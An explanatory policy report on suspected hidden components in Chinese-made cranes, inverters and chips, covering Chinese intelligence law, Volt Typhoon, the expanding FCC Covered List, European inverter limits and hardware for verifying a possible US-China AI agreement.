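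Governments sometimes hide sabotage in commercial goods. In September 2024, Israel detonated thousands of pagers it had secretly filled with explosives and sold to Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed group. The pagers carried the brand of a Taiwanese company, which said another firm had made them under licence. The operation makes hardware sabotage more plausible, but it also shows that the brand on a device may not indicate who tampered with it.

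#### What the laws require

China's National Intelligence Law took effect on June 28, 2017. Tanner (2017) translates its two most disputed provisions in *Beijing's New National Intelligence Law*. Under Article 7, every organization and citizen "shall support, assist, and cooperate with state intelligence work according to law". Under Article 14, intelligence agencies "may demand that concerned organs, organizations, or citizens provide needed support, assistance, and cooperation".

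The National People's Congress' *National Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China* (2017) also allows intelligence agencies to work abroad and punishes people who obstruct them with up to 15 days' detention or criminal prosecution. But it requires the agencies to respect human rights and gives individuals and organizations the right to report or sue agencies that exceed their powers.

The Cybersecurity Law is more specific about technical help. Its current version took effect on January 1, 2026, according to NPC Observer's *Cybersecurity Law of the People’s Republic of China*. The main duty is in Article 30. Anyone who runs a network must give the police and the state security agencies "technical support and assistance" with lawful activities to protect national security and investigate crimes, according to *Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China* (2026), a translation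 by CSET, a Georgetown University research centre.

Article 24 of the same law forbids suppliers to install malicious programs and requires them to tell users about functions that collect their information. A modem that secretly collected such information might therefore break Chinese law, but Article 2 limits the law to networks within mainland China. The law does not cover a crane in an American port, but it does cover a server in Shanghai that receives the crane's data, so the police could demand help with the server.

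Article 24 also requires suppliers to report security flaws in their products to the Chinese authorities. The state could therefore learn about a weakness in exported equipment before the foreign owner has fixed it, even without a hidden component.

#### How far do the laws reach?

The May 2017 draft of the intelligence law listed "enterprises" among those who had to help, but the final version refers only to organizations and citizens. Legal experts disagree even about what this deletion means. Tanner treats it as a softening, though one that may give businesses little practical relief. Carlsson (2025), in *Kinas underrättelselag*, a brief for the Swedish National China Centre, thinks legislators deliberately chose the broader word to cover every kind of organization.

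Carlsson adds that the law covers foreign companies' operations in China and can be read to cover Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad. If Carlsson is right, a European firm that configures crane controllers in Shanghai could receive the same demand as ZPMC. Buying a non-Chinese brand would not avoid the problem if the work still took place in China.

Huawei, the Chinese maker of telecom equipment and inverters, has fought hardest for a narrow reading of China's intelligence law. Its Chinese lawyers at Zhong Lun told the Financial Times that the law does not compel "malicious activities" and that such a demand would violate China's constitutional protection of privacy. A later submission for Huawei argued that the company could sue the government if ordered to install a backdoor, and cited millions of Chinese court cases in which firms had challenged official acts.

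Donald Clarke, a law professor at George Washington University, thinks this misunderstands China's courts, which he told Reynolds in *US Legal Expert* "are an arm of the state". Clarke also rejects the idea that a foreign subsidiary is safe, because its Chinese parent must obey the authorities and can give it orders. Huawei has cited a review by the London law firm Clifford Chance in its defence, but Sinopsis' *Lawfare by proxy* found that the review carries a disclaimer that it is not a legal opinion on how Chinese law applies.

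Huawei's lawyers are right that neither law mentions backdoors, but Clarke is more convincing about what would happen in practice. Millions of lawsuits over permits and fines do not show that a company can refuse an intelligence agency. A case in which a company refused and won would be much better evidence, but Huawei's side does not appear to have cited one. Carlsson reaches a similar conclusion by arguing that the duty to help rests more on power relations and custom than on any statute; if so, repealing both laws would change little.

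But every Chinese company faces the same pressure, including those that have never installed a secret modem, so it cannot show whether a particular modem is meant for sabotage or for counting a crane's lifts. The pressure matters more for future risk, because the state could take over a modem that a company installed years earlier to check warranty claims.

#### Volt Typhoon

The best evidence of motive comes from Volt Typhoon, the American name for a Chinese state-sponsored hacking group. *Major Cyber Incident* (Bamber and Shelley, 2026) reports that Microsoft concluded in May 2023, with medium confidence, that the group was building the ability to disrupt communications between the United States and Asia in a future crisis. In February 2024, American agencies expressed high confidence that the hackers were preparing to disrupt operational technology (CISA, *PRC State-Sponsored Actors Compromise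 and Maintain Persistent Access to U.S. Critical Infrastructure*).

The hackers had entered the office networks of communications, energy, transport and water organizations. They typically exploited a flaw in an internet-facing router, firewall or remote-access system, obtained an administrator's password, and used it to copy the database of all users' passwords. After that they did little except return occasionally for new passwords. They had kept their access to some victims for at least five years. In one confirmed case, they had entered a control system and could have moved to a second.

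The agencies inferred the hackers' purpose from their behaviour. Spies would normally have copied documents, but these hackers mainly took what they needed to stay inside the networks and learn how they worked. Similar evidence about a crane modem, such as years with no traffic except short check-ins, would help show what it was for.

China may also have admitted responsibility. Schneier's *China Sort of Admits to Being Behind Volt Typhoon* quotes a Wall Street Journal report that Chinese officials at a secret meeting in December 2024 linked intrusions at American ports, airports and water utilities to US support for Taiwan. The remarks were "indirect and somewhat ambiguous", but most of the Americans present took them as an admission.

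American countermeasures have not ended the campaign. In October 2026, researchers reported that the group had used a rapidly changing set of hijacked devices to get into hundreds of critical infrastructure networks (Kapko, 2026, *Researchers uncover Volt Typhoon’s covert, ephemeral network*). *China’s ‘Volt Typhoon’ quietly built another hacking network following US crackdown* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes a three-year operation and cites sources who said it had also affected Energy Department facilities and utilities.

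### Why build an implant at all?

Volt Typhoon establishes a motive but also weakens the argument for hidden hardware. Its hackers commonly got in through flaws in equipment from Fortinet, Ivanti, NETGEAR, Citrix and Cisco, all American companies. In a 2019 Associated Press story carried by the NZ Herald, security experts said that China did not need secret access to Huawei's routers because networks were already so insecure, and that state hackers showed no preference for one manufacturer's technology.

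A military planner might still want a hidden modem as well as stolen passwords, because owners can patch a flaw or change a password, while the modem may stay in place for a crane's whole life. But the modem is also physical evidence that an inspector can photograph and trace to a supplier. For most targets, stolen passwords are probably the better choice.

Defenders of Chinese companies also argue that a discovered implant would ruin an exporter. Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, has said he would sooner "shut the company down" than spy for Beijing, according to CyberScoop's *No ‘smoking gun’ evidence coming on Huawei, NSA official says*. The risk of ruin is a real deterrent for a company, but the company may not be the one deciding whether to install an implant, and a government preparing for war might accept losing some exports.

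How much business a manufacturer loses also depends on proof. ZPMC still delivered almost 70% of the world's new ship-to-shore cranes in the year after the House report. Its customers may have judged the accusation weak or wanted cheap cranes. Either way, a spy might reasonably expect an ordinary-looking maintenance modem to cause less trouble if found than a component with no innocent use.

### Do undocumented modems turn up in other countries' equipment?

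Non-Chinese equipment probably contains undocumented communication components too, but there is little direct evidence. DNV and Marco Ayala both describe poor documentation of remote connections as an industry-wide problem, but they are speaking from general experience. No published search of non-Chinese cranes, inverters or batteries appears to have named a product with a modem missing from its documents.

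How common such modems are makes a large difference to what one of them proves. Suppose, purely for illustration, that there is a 1% chance that a manufacturer plants implants, and that an inspection would find an undocumented modem on 80% of such a manufacturer's machines. If innocent manufacturers leave an undocumented modem on 20% of theirs, finding one raises the chance of hostile intent only to about 4%:

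(0.01 × 0.8) ÷ (0.01 × 0.8 + 0.99 × 0.2) ≈ 0.04

If innocent manufacturers install undocumented modems on only 1% of their machines, finding one raises the chance of hostile intent to about 45%. Nobody has published how often innocent manufacturers actually do this, so an expert who regards undocumented modems as routine and an official who has never seen one can draw very different conclusions from the same crane.

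### What a public accusation needs

A famous accusation from 2018 shows how little anonymous sources can settle. On October 4, Bloomberg Businessweek reported that Chinese military operatives had arranged for factories to add spy chips, some no bigger than a grain of rice, to circuit boards for the American server company Supermicro. The story cited 17 unnamed people and said the operation had reached almost 30 companies, including Apple and Amazon.

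Apple, Amazon and Supermicro denied the story in unusually specific terms. Apple said it had never found malicious chips in any of its servers. The US Department of Homeland Security and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said they had no reason to doubt the companies. In December, Supermicro announced that an outside firm had tested a sample of its boards, including the type shown in the article, and found no malicious hardware. Bloomberg stood by its reporting and published a further investigation in 2021, but nobody has publicly produced an altered board.

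The denials do not prove that every board was clean, and testing a sample could miss a chip added for one customer. But a claim about a physical object should become easier to prove with time, especially if the object went to 30 companies. No altered board has surfaced in eight years, so the story is poor evidence of Chinese hardware implants. It did hurt Supermicro, whose shares lost about 40% of their value on the day it appeared.

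To make a convincing accusation, investigators would first have to identify the part and the exact model it came from, so that other laboratories could buy the same product and examine it. They would also need a clean unit for comparison and a record of who had handled the suspect one, since a chip added in a factory can look the same as one added in a warehouse. To show what the part was for, they would have to capture its traffic or read its firmware.

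The dispute over Contec's patient monitors was more productive because CISA named the model and published its findings, so Claroty could test the same product and offer a more innocent explanation. Nobody seriously disputes that the crane modems existed, so the public argument is now about who installed them and why.

Governments may have evidence that they will not publish. Rob Joyce, then a senior cybersecurity adviser at the US National Security Agency, told CyberScoop in 2019 that the public should not expect a "smoking gun" on Huawei, partly because officials had to protect their ability to watch and defeat the threat. This is a legitimate reason for secrecy, but officials could give the same reason if they had no evidence, so outsiders should not count it as proof.

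### Acting before there is proof

A government can buy from another supplier without proving that the first one is guilty. If it waits for proof of sabotage, the first clear proof may be the attack. A supplier's intentions can also change after delivery, so a modem that was harmless when a port bought its crane may not stay harmless for the next 20 years. Joyce compared letting China design much of a 5G mobile network to "asking the burglar to build your house". The same caution applies even if China has not yet sabotaged any equipment.

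How much precaution is worth buying depends on the chance of an attack through the component (p), the damage it would do (H), the share of that risk the precaution would remove (r) and the cost of the precaution (C). On this reasoning, the precaution is worthwhile if

p × r × H > C

Suppose an attack on a port would cost $10 billion and has a 1% chance of happening, and that replacing the port's cranes would only halve that chance, because an attacker could still use a stolen password. The port should be willing to spend up to $50 million on replacing them. Ten new cranes at $10 million each would cost twice that. Removing an unneeded modem takes a technician perhaps an afternoon, so it makes sense even if the chance of an attack is tiny.

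Uncertainty about intent matters more when the response is expensive. Disconnecting an unexplained modem is cheap, so an owner should do it even without knowing who installed it or why. Banning a manufacturer costs much more and needs a stronger argument, either that hostile use is reasonably likely or that the damage would be enormous.

Excluding Chinese equipment costs customers money even if the equipment is harmless. In May 2026, the European Union excluded Chinese inverters from projects it funds, and China's commerce ministry complained that the EU had acted "without any concrete evidence". Ma, writing in the Global Times, cites a Reuters report that the exclusion could affect more than a fifth of new solar capacity and push developers towards more expensive suppliers. Ma also cites warnings from industry and investors that European manufacturers could not replace the Chinese ones any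 time soon. The Global Times is owned by the Chinese state and has an obvious interest in stressing these costs.

Suspicion also harms the companies. The Cipher Brief's *How China's Intelligence Law Backfired* (2024) argues that the intelligence law led foreign governments to scrutinize all Chinese companies and citizens. Manufacturers have little chance to clear themselves, because even if they open their hardware to inspectors, they cannot prove that they would refuse a future order from Beijing.

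Precautions aimed at one country can also leave risks from elsewhere unexamined. A port that replaces its Chinese cranes but doesn't inspect the new ones may end up with another undocumented modem, and the old passwords may still work.

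## How did restrictions spread from named companies to whole classes of equipment?

In March 2021, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) put equipment from five Chinese companies on its Covered List of products and services judged to pose an unacceptable risk to US national security. By the end of July 2026, the list also included drones, consumer routers, power inverters and mobile robots made in any foreign country. A listing keeps new models off the US market but mostly doesn't affect existing equipment. In its published reasons for adding the new categories, the government cited concerns about foreign supply and remote connections, not the discovery of a hidden part.

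### How a listing works

By law, the FCC can list a product only after Congress, the Commerce Department, a national security agency or another authorized body decides that the product poses an unacceptable risk. For the recent categories, the White House convened a group of agencies, which sent the FCC written findings called National Security Determinations. The FCC (2026) explains in a fact sheet that it must then update the list.

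The listing works through equipment authorization, the approval that most electronic devices need before anyone can import, market or sell them in the United States. Applicants must certify that their device is not on the list, and the FCC's rules forbid approval if it is. The FCC received the determinations on inverters and robots on July 27, 2026, and updated the list the next day. Pillsbury notes that the change took effect immediately.

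Models that the FCC approved before a listing normally stay on sale, so a solar developer could still buy a foreign-made inverter in December 2026 if the FCC had approved that model in June. *Updated Foreign Inverter Ban* (Martin, 2026) says the manufacturer can also keep sending the inverter basic software and firmware updates. The listing does not restrict the cloud connections through which manufacturers could switch off inverters already installed in the United States.

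The FCC normally forbids changes to listed equipment, so an approved model may become impossible to build when its parts run out. Router companies met this problem within two months. Since May 2026, the FCC has granted one-year waivers that let them replace scarce parts in approved consumer routers, according to its *Protecting Against National Security Threats to the Communications Supply Chain* (2026). TechRadar's *The FCC has started to ban gadgets with 'foreign surveillance chips' inside* reports that the FCC granted its first waiver for robotics in October, to the chipmaker Intel for foreign-made factory robots.

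### From companies to categories

The FCC first used the list only to restrict carriers that receive federal subsidies for phone and broadband service in rural and other high-cost areas (Congressional Research Service, 2023). Those carriers could not use listed equipment, but other customers could still buy it. In November 2021, Congress told the FCC to stop approving listed equipment for anyone, and the FCC adopted rules for this a year later.

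The FCC gives the date of each entry:

| Date | What the FCC added | What defines the entry |
|---|---|---|
| March 12, 2021 | Equipment from Huawei, ZTE, Hytera, Hikvision and Dahua | Company |
| March and September 2022 | Security products from the Russian company Kaspersky, and services from four Chinese telecom groups | Company |
| July 23, 2024 | Kaspersky's antivirus software | Company |
| December 22, 2025 | Foreign-made drones and their critical components | Place of production |
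| December 22, 2025 | Equipment described in a defence law, including DJI's | Company |
| March 23, 2026 | Foreign-made consumer routers | Place of production |
| July 7, 2026 | International telecom services from Digitalsystem Technology | Company |
| July 28, 2026 | Foreign-made inverters and advanced robots | Place of production |

Some of the early entries also depend on how customers use the equipment. Cameras from Hikvision and Dahua, for example, are on the list only when they are used for purposes such as public safety or guarding critical infrastructure. In practice, the FCC has blocked all their new models. It requires each company to submit a plan for preventing those uses, and by June 2026 it had not approved any. Part of the delay came from a 2024 court ruling that the FCC's definition of "critical infrastructure" was "unjustifiably broad". The FCC adopted a new definition in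 July 2026.

On June 26, 2026, the FCC tightened the rules for these older entries by banning further imports and marketing of equipment it had approved before its 2022 rules. The ban covers only equipment listed in 2024 or earlier. The FCC's *Public Safety and Homeland Security Bureau and Office of Engineering and Technology* (2026) records objections from dealers in Hikvision cameras. One had $500,000 of stock, and another earned all its revenue from the brand. The FCC replied that national security outweighed their losses and that other companies sold alternatives. Dealers can still import and sell approved Hikvision models for uses the listing doesn't cover, and owners can keep their cameras.

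The drone entry of December 2025 was the first to cover a whole class of products based on where they were made. Within about two weeks, the FCC narrowed it by exempting drones that the Pentagon had already vetted and those with enough American content. It later exempted toy drones. *The FCC Covered List* (Badgi, 2026) describes the overall change as a move from specific high-risk suppliers to entire categories of foreign technology, though the table shows that the FCC still lists individual companies.

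No further category appears to have been added to the list by early December 2026. The list does not cover cranes or batteries, despite the modems reported in both, and it does not name ZPMC. Its growth has therefore followed officials' concerns about supply and connectivity more closely than the reported discoveries of undisclosed components.

### What makes a product foreign?

The recent category entries apply regardless of the producer's nationality. A new inverter model that a German or American company builds in Germany needs an exemption, just as a Chinese one does. A Chinese-owned factory in Texas could make inverters that count as domestic if they contain enough American parts and no other entry covers the company.

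To count as domestic, a product must normally be manufactured in the United States, and American components must make up more than 65% of its total component cost. The government already used this test for its own purchases. The threshold rises to 75% for products delivered from 2029.

Suppose a factory in Ohio assembles an inverter from $700 of American parts and $300 of foreign parts. The inverter would count as domestic if delivered by the end of 2028, but as foreign if delivered in 2029.

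This test measures where the money is spent, which is a poor guide to who could control the device. The Ohio factory could spend $20 of its remaining $300 on a Chinese cellular module and still pass. A foreign manufacturer could fail because it bought heavy copper coils and a metal case abroad, neither of which can send or receive anything. The test makes more sense if the government mainly wants factories at home that could keep supplying the country in a crisis.

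Morrison Foerster's *Foreign-Produced Technology in the Crosshairs* (2026) summarizes the separate definition of advanced robots as covering mobile, networked robots that weigh over 4.4 pounds and can navigate at least partly on their own. The definition excludes fixed industrial robots, medical devices, connected vehicles and drones.

### Two definitions of an inverter

The FCC added inverters to the list and changed its definition of an inverter 23 days later, on August 20, 2026. The new definition is narrower in some ways and wider in others.

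| | July 28 definition | August 20 definition |
|---|---|---|
| Connection to the grid | Not required | Must be intended to run in parallel with the public grid |
| Communication | Wi-Fi, cellular, Bluetooth or a "similar connection" | The same, but explicitly including Ethernet and other wired links |
| Communication part not yet fitted | Not mentioned | Counts if the inverter is designed to accept one |
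| Products eligible for a US manufacturing tax credit | No special treatment | Count as domestic |

Broadband Breakfast reported the revision as a reversal of the broad July restrictions, which is fair for off-grid inverters, such as one that powers a remote cabin. But the text on communications became broader, or at least clearer. The Department of War maintained that the July wording had always included wired connections, though Martin notes that many people had asked whether it did.

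The August definition covers equipment that can accept a communication part, which matters most for hidden or missing modems. A manufacturer might sell an inverter with an empty socket and let the owner plug in a cellular modem later. An inspector who opened the inverter on delivery would correctly report that it had no modem. The definition still covers this inverter, so nobody needs to establish whether a radio is present, switched on or documented. Leaving the radio out does not exempt an inverter unless the manufacturer also removes the means of adding one.

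Because off-grid inverters are exempt, new models of the roadside inverters that the Federal Highway Administration warned about in 2025 can enter the market freely if they never feed the public grid. A failure in such a system may have only local effects, but a radio in it could still collect data.

The tax-credit exception has a different justification. According to the FCC, the department concluded that Congress and the president had already decided, through the tax law, to treat these inverters as domestic. The department did not say that anyone had tested them. The tax law does exclude products made with substantial help from certain foreign-controlled companies, which is closer to a security test than adding up the cost of parts. But Martin finds it unclear whether those exclusions affect which inverters are "eligible" for the FCC's purposes.

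### Conditional Approval and federal purchases

A company whose new product counts as foreign can apply for Conditional Approval. The Department of War or the Department of Homeland Security can grant it for drones, routers and inverters, but only the Department of War can grant it for robots. Approved products can then go through the FCC's ordinary authorization process. By late April 2026, the router companies with approvals included Netgear, Adtran, Amazon and eero.

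These approvals are temporary. Wiley Rein's *Covered List Roundup* (2026) reports that an applicant must also commit to a plan for moving production of the device to the United States. A foreign manufacturer with an excellent product may therefore be unable to qualify if it does not want to build an American factory. An approval could reflect the security of the product, the promise of a factory or both, and the government does not have to explain which.

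Manufacturers can import small batches of unapproved inverters for development or testing, but they cannot market or sell them. This at least lets American laboratories examine new foreign models.

The July listings do not stop the federal government from buying or using equipment it has called an unacceptable risk, probably because the FCC regulates private and commercial use of radio, while another agency manages the government's own. Congress has restricted federal purchases through separate laws, including one on products from certain foreign chipmakers. The exemption does not show that officials consider the listed inverters safe, but it leaves federal purchases and use unrestricted wherever no other law applies.

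### Parts inside other companies' products

Until recently, a company on the list could still supply parts for other companies' products. Huawei, for example, could not get a new camera approved, but another manufacturer could put a Huawei chip in its own camera and apply for approval. The FCC raised the idea of restricting such parts in 2022. In October 2025 it banned new devices that contain a listed company's ready-made radio module, if the list covers that module.

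A wider rule took effect on October 13, 2026. It applies to "logic-bearing" components, which are roughly the parts that process digital signals. The FCC includes any component that uses digital techniques with timing signals faster than 9,000 pulses a second, or that uses radio-frequency energy to process data. It chose 9,000 pulses because that is the lowest frequency at which it regulates radio interference. The rule covers processors, cellular modules, battery management systems and motor controllers, but not metal cases, resistors, plain battery cells or motors without controllers.

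The FCC asks whether it would have to refuse the device if the listed company had made all of it. If so, one logic-bearing component from that company is enough to block the device, whoever built the rest. The rule does not depend on the component having a known flaw, but it has three important limits:

- It applies only to companies identified on the list. A company that merely makes routers or inverters abroad can still supply chips to others.
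- It applies only where the company's entry covers that type of device.
- It leaves out software and firmware, partly because the FCC thought a ban would be hard to enforce.

An undisclosed modem from an unlisted Chinese supplier could therefore pass. The FCC considered a much broader ban on components from any company under a foreign adversary's control or jurisdiction, which could have covered most Chinese chips. It declined for the time being because it had received little evidence to support the ban.

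#### The first two blocked devices

The FCC first used the rule on October 22, to block a dashboard camera and a wireless video transmitter. *FCC bans two devices with surveillance chips linked to Huawei* (Smalley, 2026) reports that both contained chips made by HiSilicon, a Huawei subsidiary. The FCC noted that HiSilicon advertised its products as designed for the surveillance market and able to detect faces. FCC chairman Brendan Carr called the two devices potential spyware. Face detection is a common camera feature, and the advertising is not evidence that either device sent video to Huawei, but the rule did not require such evidence.

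HiSilicon does not have its own entry. *美国首次动用新规，搭载海思芯片的设备被拦截* (赖, 2026), an article from the Chinese news site Guancha, explains that Huawei's entry also covers its subsidiaries and affiliates. The FCC names some affiliates but warns that its list is incomplete, so a manufacturer may have to investigate who owns each of its chip suppliers. Wiley Rein identifies this as a particular difficulty in complying with the rule.

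It is also unclear how the FCC found the chips. The applicants may have declared them, or someone may have recognized them in the interior photographs that companies submit when they seek approval for a device. The difference matters because the rule relies heavily on what applicants say about their own products, and a company that deliberately hid a component from buyers would have little reason to declare it to the FCC.

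The FCC has proposed asking applicants for full hardware and software bills of materials, with the country of origin of each logic-bearing component. Of the measures it has considered, this would most help a buyer or inspector find an undisclosed part, especially if the FCC let buyers see the lists. The US semiconductor industry's trade association objects that complete lists could expose trade secrets and burden companies whose products have very many parts. It would prefer that companies certify that they manage supply-chain risks properly, which would protect their secrets but leave an inspector without a parts list to compare with the circuit board.

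#### Is a Huawei chip as risky as a Huawei device?

The FCC justified the component rule by finding that a device with a listed company's chip poses "essentially the same" risks as a device made entirely by that company. It argued that chips run code beneath the operating system, where ordinary security software is unlikely to detect it. A malicious function could also lie dormant for years.

These are good reasons to worry about a chip, but the comparison with a whole camera goes too far because the camera's maker usually controls its updates and the servers it contacts. A company that supplies one chip may control neither, so a malicious function in the chip would still need some way to receive instructions or send out data. The risk depends on what the component does, since a cellular module has its own connection to outside networks, while a chip that controls a motor may have none.

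CTIA, which represents the US wireless industry, asked the FCC to limit the rule to components that can redirect users' data or make it visible. The FCC replied that a compromised chip could also weaken encryption or disrupt a device without accessing anyone's data. That is a fair reply, but it does not show that every logic-bearing chip is equally dangerous.

### The Commerce Department's separate powers

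Under a 2019 executive order, the Commerce Department can also prohibit technology transactions involving companies tied to foreign adversaries. It used this power in June 2024 to ban Kaspersky's antivirus software, and the FCC then added the software to its list based on that decision. The proposed ban on TP-Link routers also came from the Commerce Department.

The department's most ambitious use of the power is its connected-vehicle rule of January 2025. As issued, it bars the import and sale of passenger cars containing certain software linked to China or Russia, starting with model year 2027. A similar ban on the hardware that connects cars to outside networks starts with model year 2030. Manufacturers under Chinese or Russian control cannot sell connected cars even if they build them in the United States.

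The vehicle rule fits fears about Chinese access better than the FCC's recent categories do. It targets the parts that communicate and the countries that worry officials, so a carmaker can keep selling a Japanese-built car by replacing a Chinese modem. It also gives manufacturers several years to find other suppliers. But someone has to trace who owns those suppliers, which may be difficult when a small module has passed through several companies. A rule based on place of production avoids some of that work because it treats allied and rival countries alike.

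The FCC and the Commerce Department now regulate much the same risk. In *How FCC Covered List Blitz Is Sidelining Commerce Dept*, Peter Jeydel, a lawyer at Troutman, argues that the FCC's recent rules raise serious questions about the future of the office responsible for Commerce's powers in this area. Speed may be one reason to prefer the FCC. It listed inverters a day after receiving the determination, but officials had little chance to learn from manufacturers what their wording would cover. The revision in August suggests that manufacturers' advice would have helped.

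### Objections and replies

#### Protectionism

China's Ministry of Commerce condemned the inverter and robot listings on July 30, 2026. A spokesperson said the listings discriminated against Chinese companies and called on the United States to revoke them immediately, according to Xinhua's *China says U.S. FCC's "Covered List" expansion discriminates against Chinese products* (2026). The ministry also accused Washington of "market distortion and unilateral bullying" and threatened unspecified "resolute countermeasures" if the United States went ahead.

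The listings apply to every foreign country, which weakens the charge that they discriminate against China. Still, Morrison Foerster observes that people widely understand them to target China, and Chinese companies dominate the inverter market. The stronger objection is that the rules favour American factories. Both the domestic-content test and the onshoring plan reward companies for producing in the United States, whether or not this makes the product harder to attack.

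The government is fairly open about this aim, and its determination on inverters lists the lack of a secure American supply as a threat in its own right. A country that cannot make inverters would run short if a war interrupted imports, so domestic production can be a legitimate security goal. But the same argument would justify protecting many industries, and factories in allied countries could provide part of the same insurance. The argument also gives no reason to believe that a particular imported inverter contains a hidden radio.

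If a rule covers all foreign production, a Chinese company cannot avoid it by moving assembly to Vietnam or selling through a foreign brand. But the rule also excludes new products from companies that nobody suspects.

#### Cost and supply

Sungrow warned before the listing that American brands held only about 10% of the US inverter market and that building a complete domestic supply chain could take five years (Xu, 2026, *US ban on Chinese inverters would harm local power industry, firms warn*). Sungrow sells inverters in the United States, so it had an interest in discouraging a ban.

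Other figures suggest the shortage is real but perhaps shrinking. In its determination, the government used 2020 data showing that American manufacturers supplied 7% of US shipments. PV Tech's *US government bans foreign-produced inverters* notes that companies have built more factories since then. PV Tech's research arm expected domestic capacity to reach 40 gigawatts a year by the end of 2026, still less than the utility-scale solar capacity the US government expected developers to install that year.

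Because approved models remain on sale, the listing should not cause an immediate shortage on that scale. The damage will probably grow as those models age and foreign manufacturers release better ones elsewhere. Exemptions could reduce it, but a developer planning a solar farm cannot be sure which products will be exempt.

The FCC previously estimated that banning every component from listed companies would cost American businesses about $50 million a year, according to 赖. The rule it adopted is narrower. The FCC also argued that manufacturers should pay to check their suppliers because their customers cannot inspect the chips themselves. This is its most persuasive answer on cost, and it applies equally to parts from unlisted companies.

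#### Evidence and scope

The government banned inverters six months after the Department of Energy's reassuring analysis in January. The analysis would be a stronger objection if hidden radios had been the basis for the ban, but the government gave other reasons, which the tests had not refuted. The tests do make it harder to present the ban as a response to proven sabotage.

CTA, the trade body for the US consumer electronics industry, asked the FCC to keep the scope and timetable of its prohibitions closely tied to the security finding behind each entry. This is a sensible protection against gradual expansion. But the FCC extended the old entries for named companies to cover chips in other manufacturers' products, relying partly on its general powers over radio equipment and its own technical judgement.

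Carr said on September 30 that the listing process was "working exceptionally well" (Neenan, 2026, *Carr Defends Covered List Expansions*). The process has produced bans quickly, but it is much harder to judge whether it has reduced the danger, since the approved models remain in use and many are still on sale.

### Narrower limits in Europe

The European Union's 2026 restrictions on inverters are more limited than the American rule. They exclude suppliers that the EU considers "high-risk" from energy projects that receive EU money. A developer using private money can still install a Chinese inverter, and an EU-funded project can still use one made in Japan. The American rule applies regardless of who pays for the project or whether the producing country is an ally.

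Even this narrower policy could affect nearly 14% of the EU's solar demand through 2030, according to a Wood Mackenzie estimate reported by PV Tech. The Global Times cited a higher estimate of more than a fifth of new capacity. In late November, Wood Mackenzie also warned that the restrictions could reduce solar installations by 6% in half of the continent.

PV Tech's researchers argued the same month that neither the American nor the European policy addresses the main problem, which is where inverter manufacturers get their parts. This seriously weakens both policies against undisclosed components. A European brand can pass the EU's supplier test even if its communication board comes from a factory in China, and the American content test can allow the same board if it is cheap enough.

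In November 2024, Lithuania's parliament passed a law that prohibits remote access to the control systems of solar, wind and storage plants larger than 100 kilowatts by manufacturers from countries Lithuania regards as security threats, including China. The law applied to new plants from May 2025 and gave existing ones until May 2026 to comply. Owners could keep their Chinese inverters if they blocked the manufacturer's remote access to the controls.

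Unlike the FCC's inverter listing, the Lithuanian approach covers equipment already in use, and it avoids the cost of replacing working machines. It addresses the best-established risk, that a manufacturer will misuse a known connection. It would not have helped the households whose inverters Deye shut down, because household systems are usually far below the 100-kilowatt threshold. It also does not address hidden cellular modems, so a plant that relies on it still needs someone to open a few inverters and check for them.

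## Would devices for verifying an AI agreement face the same suspicion?

Verification devices would probably face the same suspicion, and in some ways they would deserve it more than cranes do. If the United States and China agreed to limit certain kinds of AI work, each might want hardware in the other's data centers to check compliance. Each country would then have equipment that its rival helped build sitting beside some of its most valuable secrets. But unlike the ports with modems on their cranes, both governments would know the equipment was there, would have agreed on its purpose, and could take units apart to check them.

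No such agreement exists yet, and most of the devices exist only as designs. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp et al., 2025) already warns that without strong precautions, the devices could contain hidden functions for espionage or sabotage.

### What the devices would do

An AI agreement might cap the size of training runs, or require safety tests before a company releases a powerful model. An inspecting state would need to know whether the host country's AI chips did the work the host declared, and whether they did any undeclared work. The host would want to prove that its declaration was accurate and complete without handing over its models, code or users' messages.

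| Device | What it would show the inspector | How someone could abuse it |
|---|---|---|
| Network tap | What data passed through a cable | Copying models or messages, or blocking traffic |
| Security module on an AI chip | Which programs the chip ran | Reading the chip's memory or disabling the chip |
| Power sensor | How hard the chips were working | Inferring secret data from very detailed readings |
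| Location check | Roughly where a chip is | Finding military sites |

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes a network tap that covers every cable between a data center and the outside world. The tap computes a hash of the data passing through, a kind of checksum from which nobody can normally reconstruct the data. The inspector receives only the hashes, and the host stores the data. Later, the inspector can pick some hashes and demand that the host supply the matching data to a separate, secured computing cluster, which checks it against the hashes and re-runs the declared work. If the host had misreported one record in a thousand, checking 3,200 records at random would have a 96% chance of finding at least one misreported record.

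Baker and colleagues also consider taps inside the cluster, on the links between servers or between individual chips. These would reveal more about the work, but they would have to record only samples, because the data from one link could fill a one-terabyte drive within about ten seconds.

Security modules would sit closer to the computation. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes modules that would act as a trusted third party between states, inside enclosures that could resist tampering by a government. Scher and Thiergart write in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024) that such a module might save snapshots of a chip's memory or control which other chips the chip can communicate with. They think engineers could design and test one version in under two years, then add it to existing chips.

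In some proposals, AI chips would slow down unless they regularly received a digital permission from the inspector. This would give a rival state much the same power that Deye used to disable its customers' inverters in 2024, though the host would have consented in advance. Baker and colleagues suggest a milder version in which the host issues the permissions and the inspector can see them but not veto them. A government that worries about kill switches in solar equipment would probably accept only this version.

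How much a power sensor can reveal depends on how often it takes a reading. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager et al., 2025) reports that measuring a chip's power use 1,000 times a second can leak the data it is processing, while totals over longer periods don't carry the same risk. If firmware sets the sampling rate, an update could turn a safe sensor into a spying device without adding any parts.

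A location check could time a chip's replies to servers around the world. If a reply arrives within 10 milliseconds, the chip can be at most 1,500 kilometres from the server, because light could not make a longer round trip in that time. Scher and Thiergart note that each chip needs a secret key to sign its replies, and anyone who extracted the key could make the chip appear to be somewhere else. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would add location tracking to existing chips through firmware updates, but only in a supplementary role because of its limits.

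### Whose chips can both sides trust?

Building the checks into AI chips would give the inspector the clearest view of the chips' work but require the most trust in suppliers. The inspector might distrust the company that designed the chip, the factory that made it and the data center that runs it. Chip security also has a poor record even without sabotage. Baker and colleagues cite Intel's count of 55 vulnerabilities found during 2024 in Intel's and AMD's technologies for protecting data and starting up securely.

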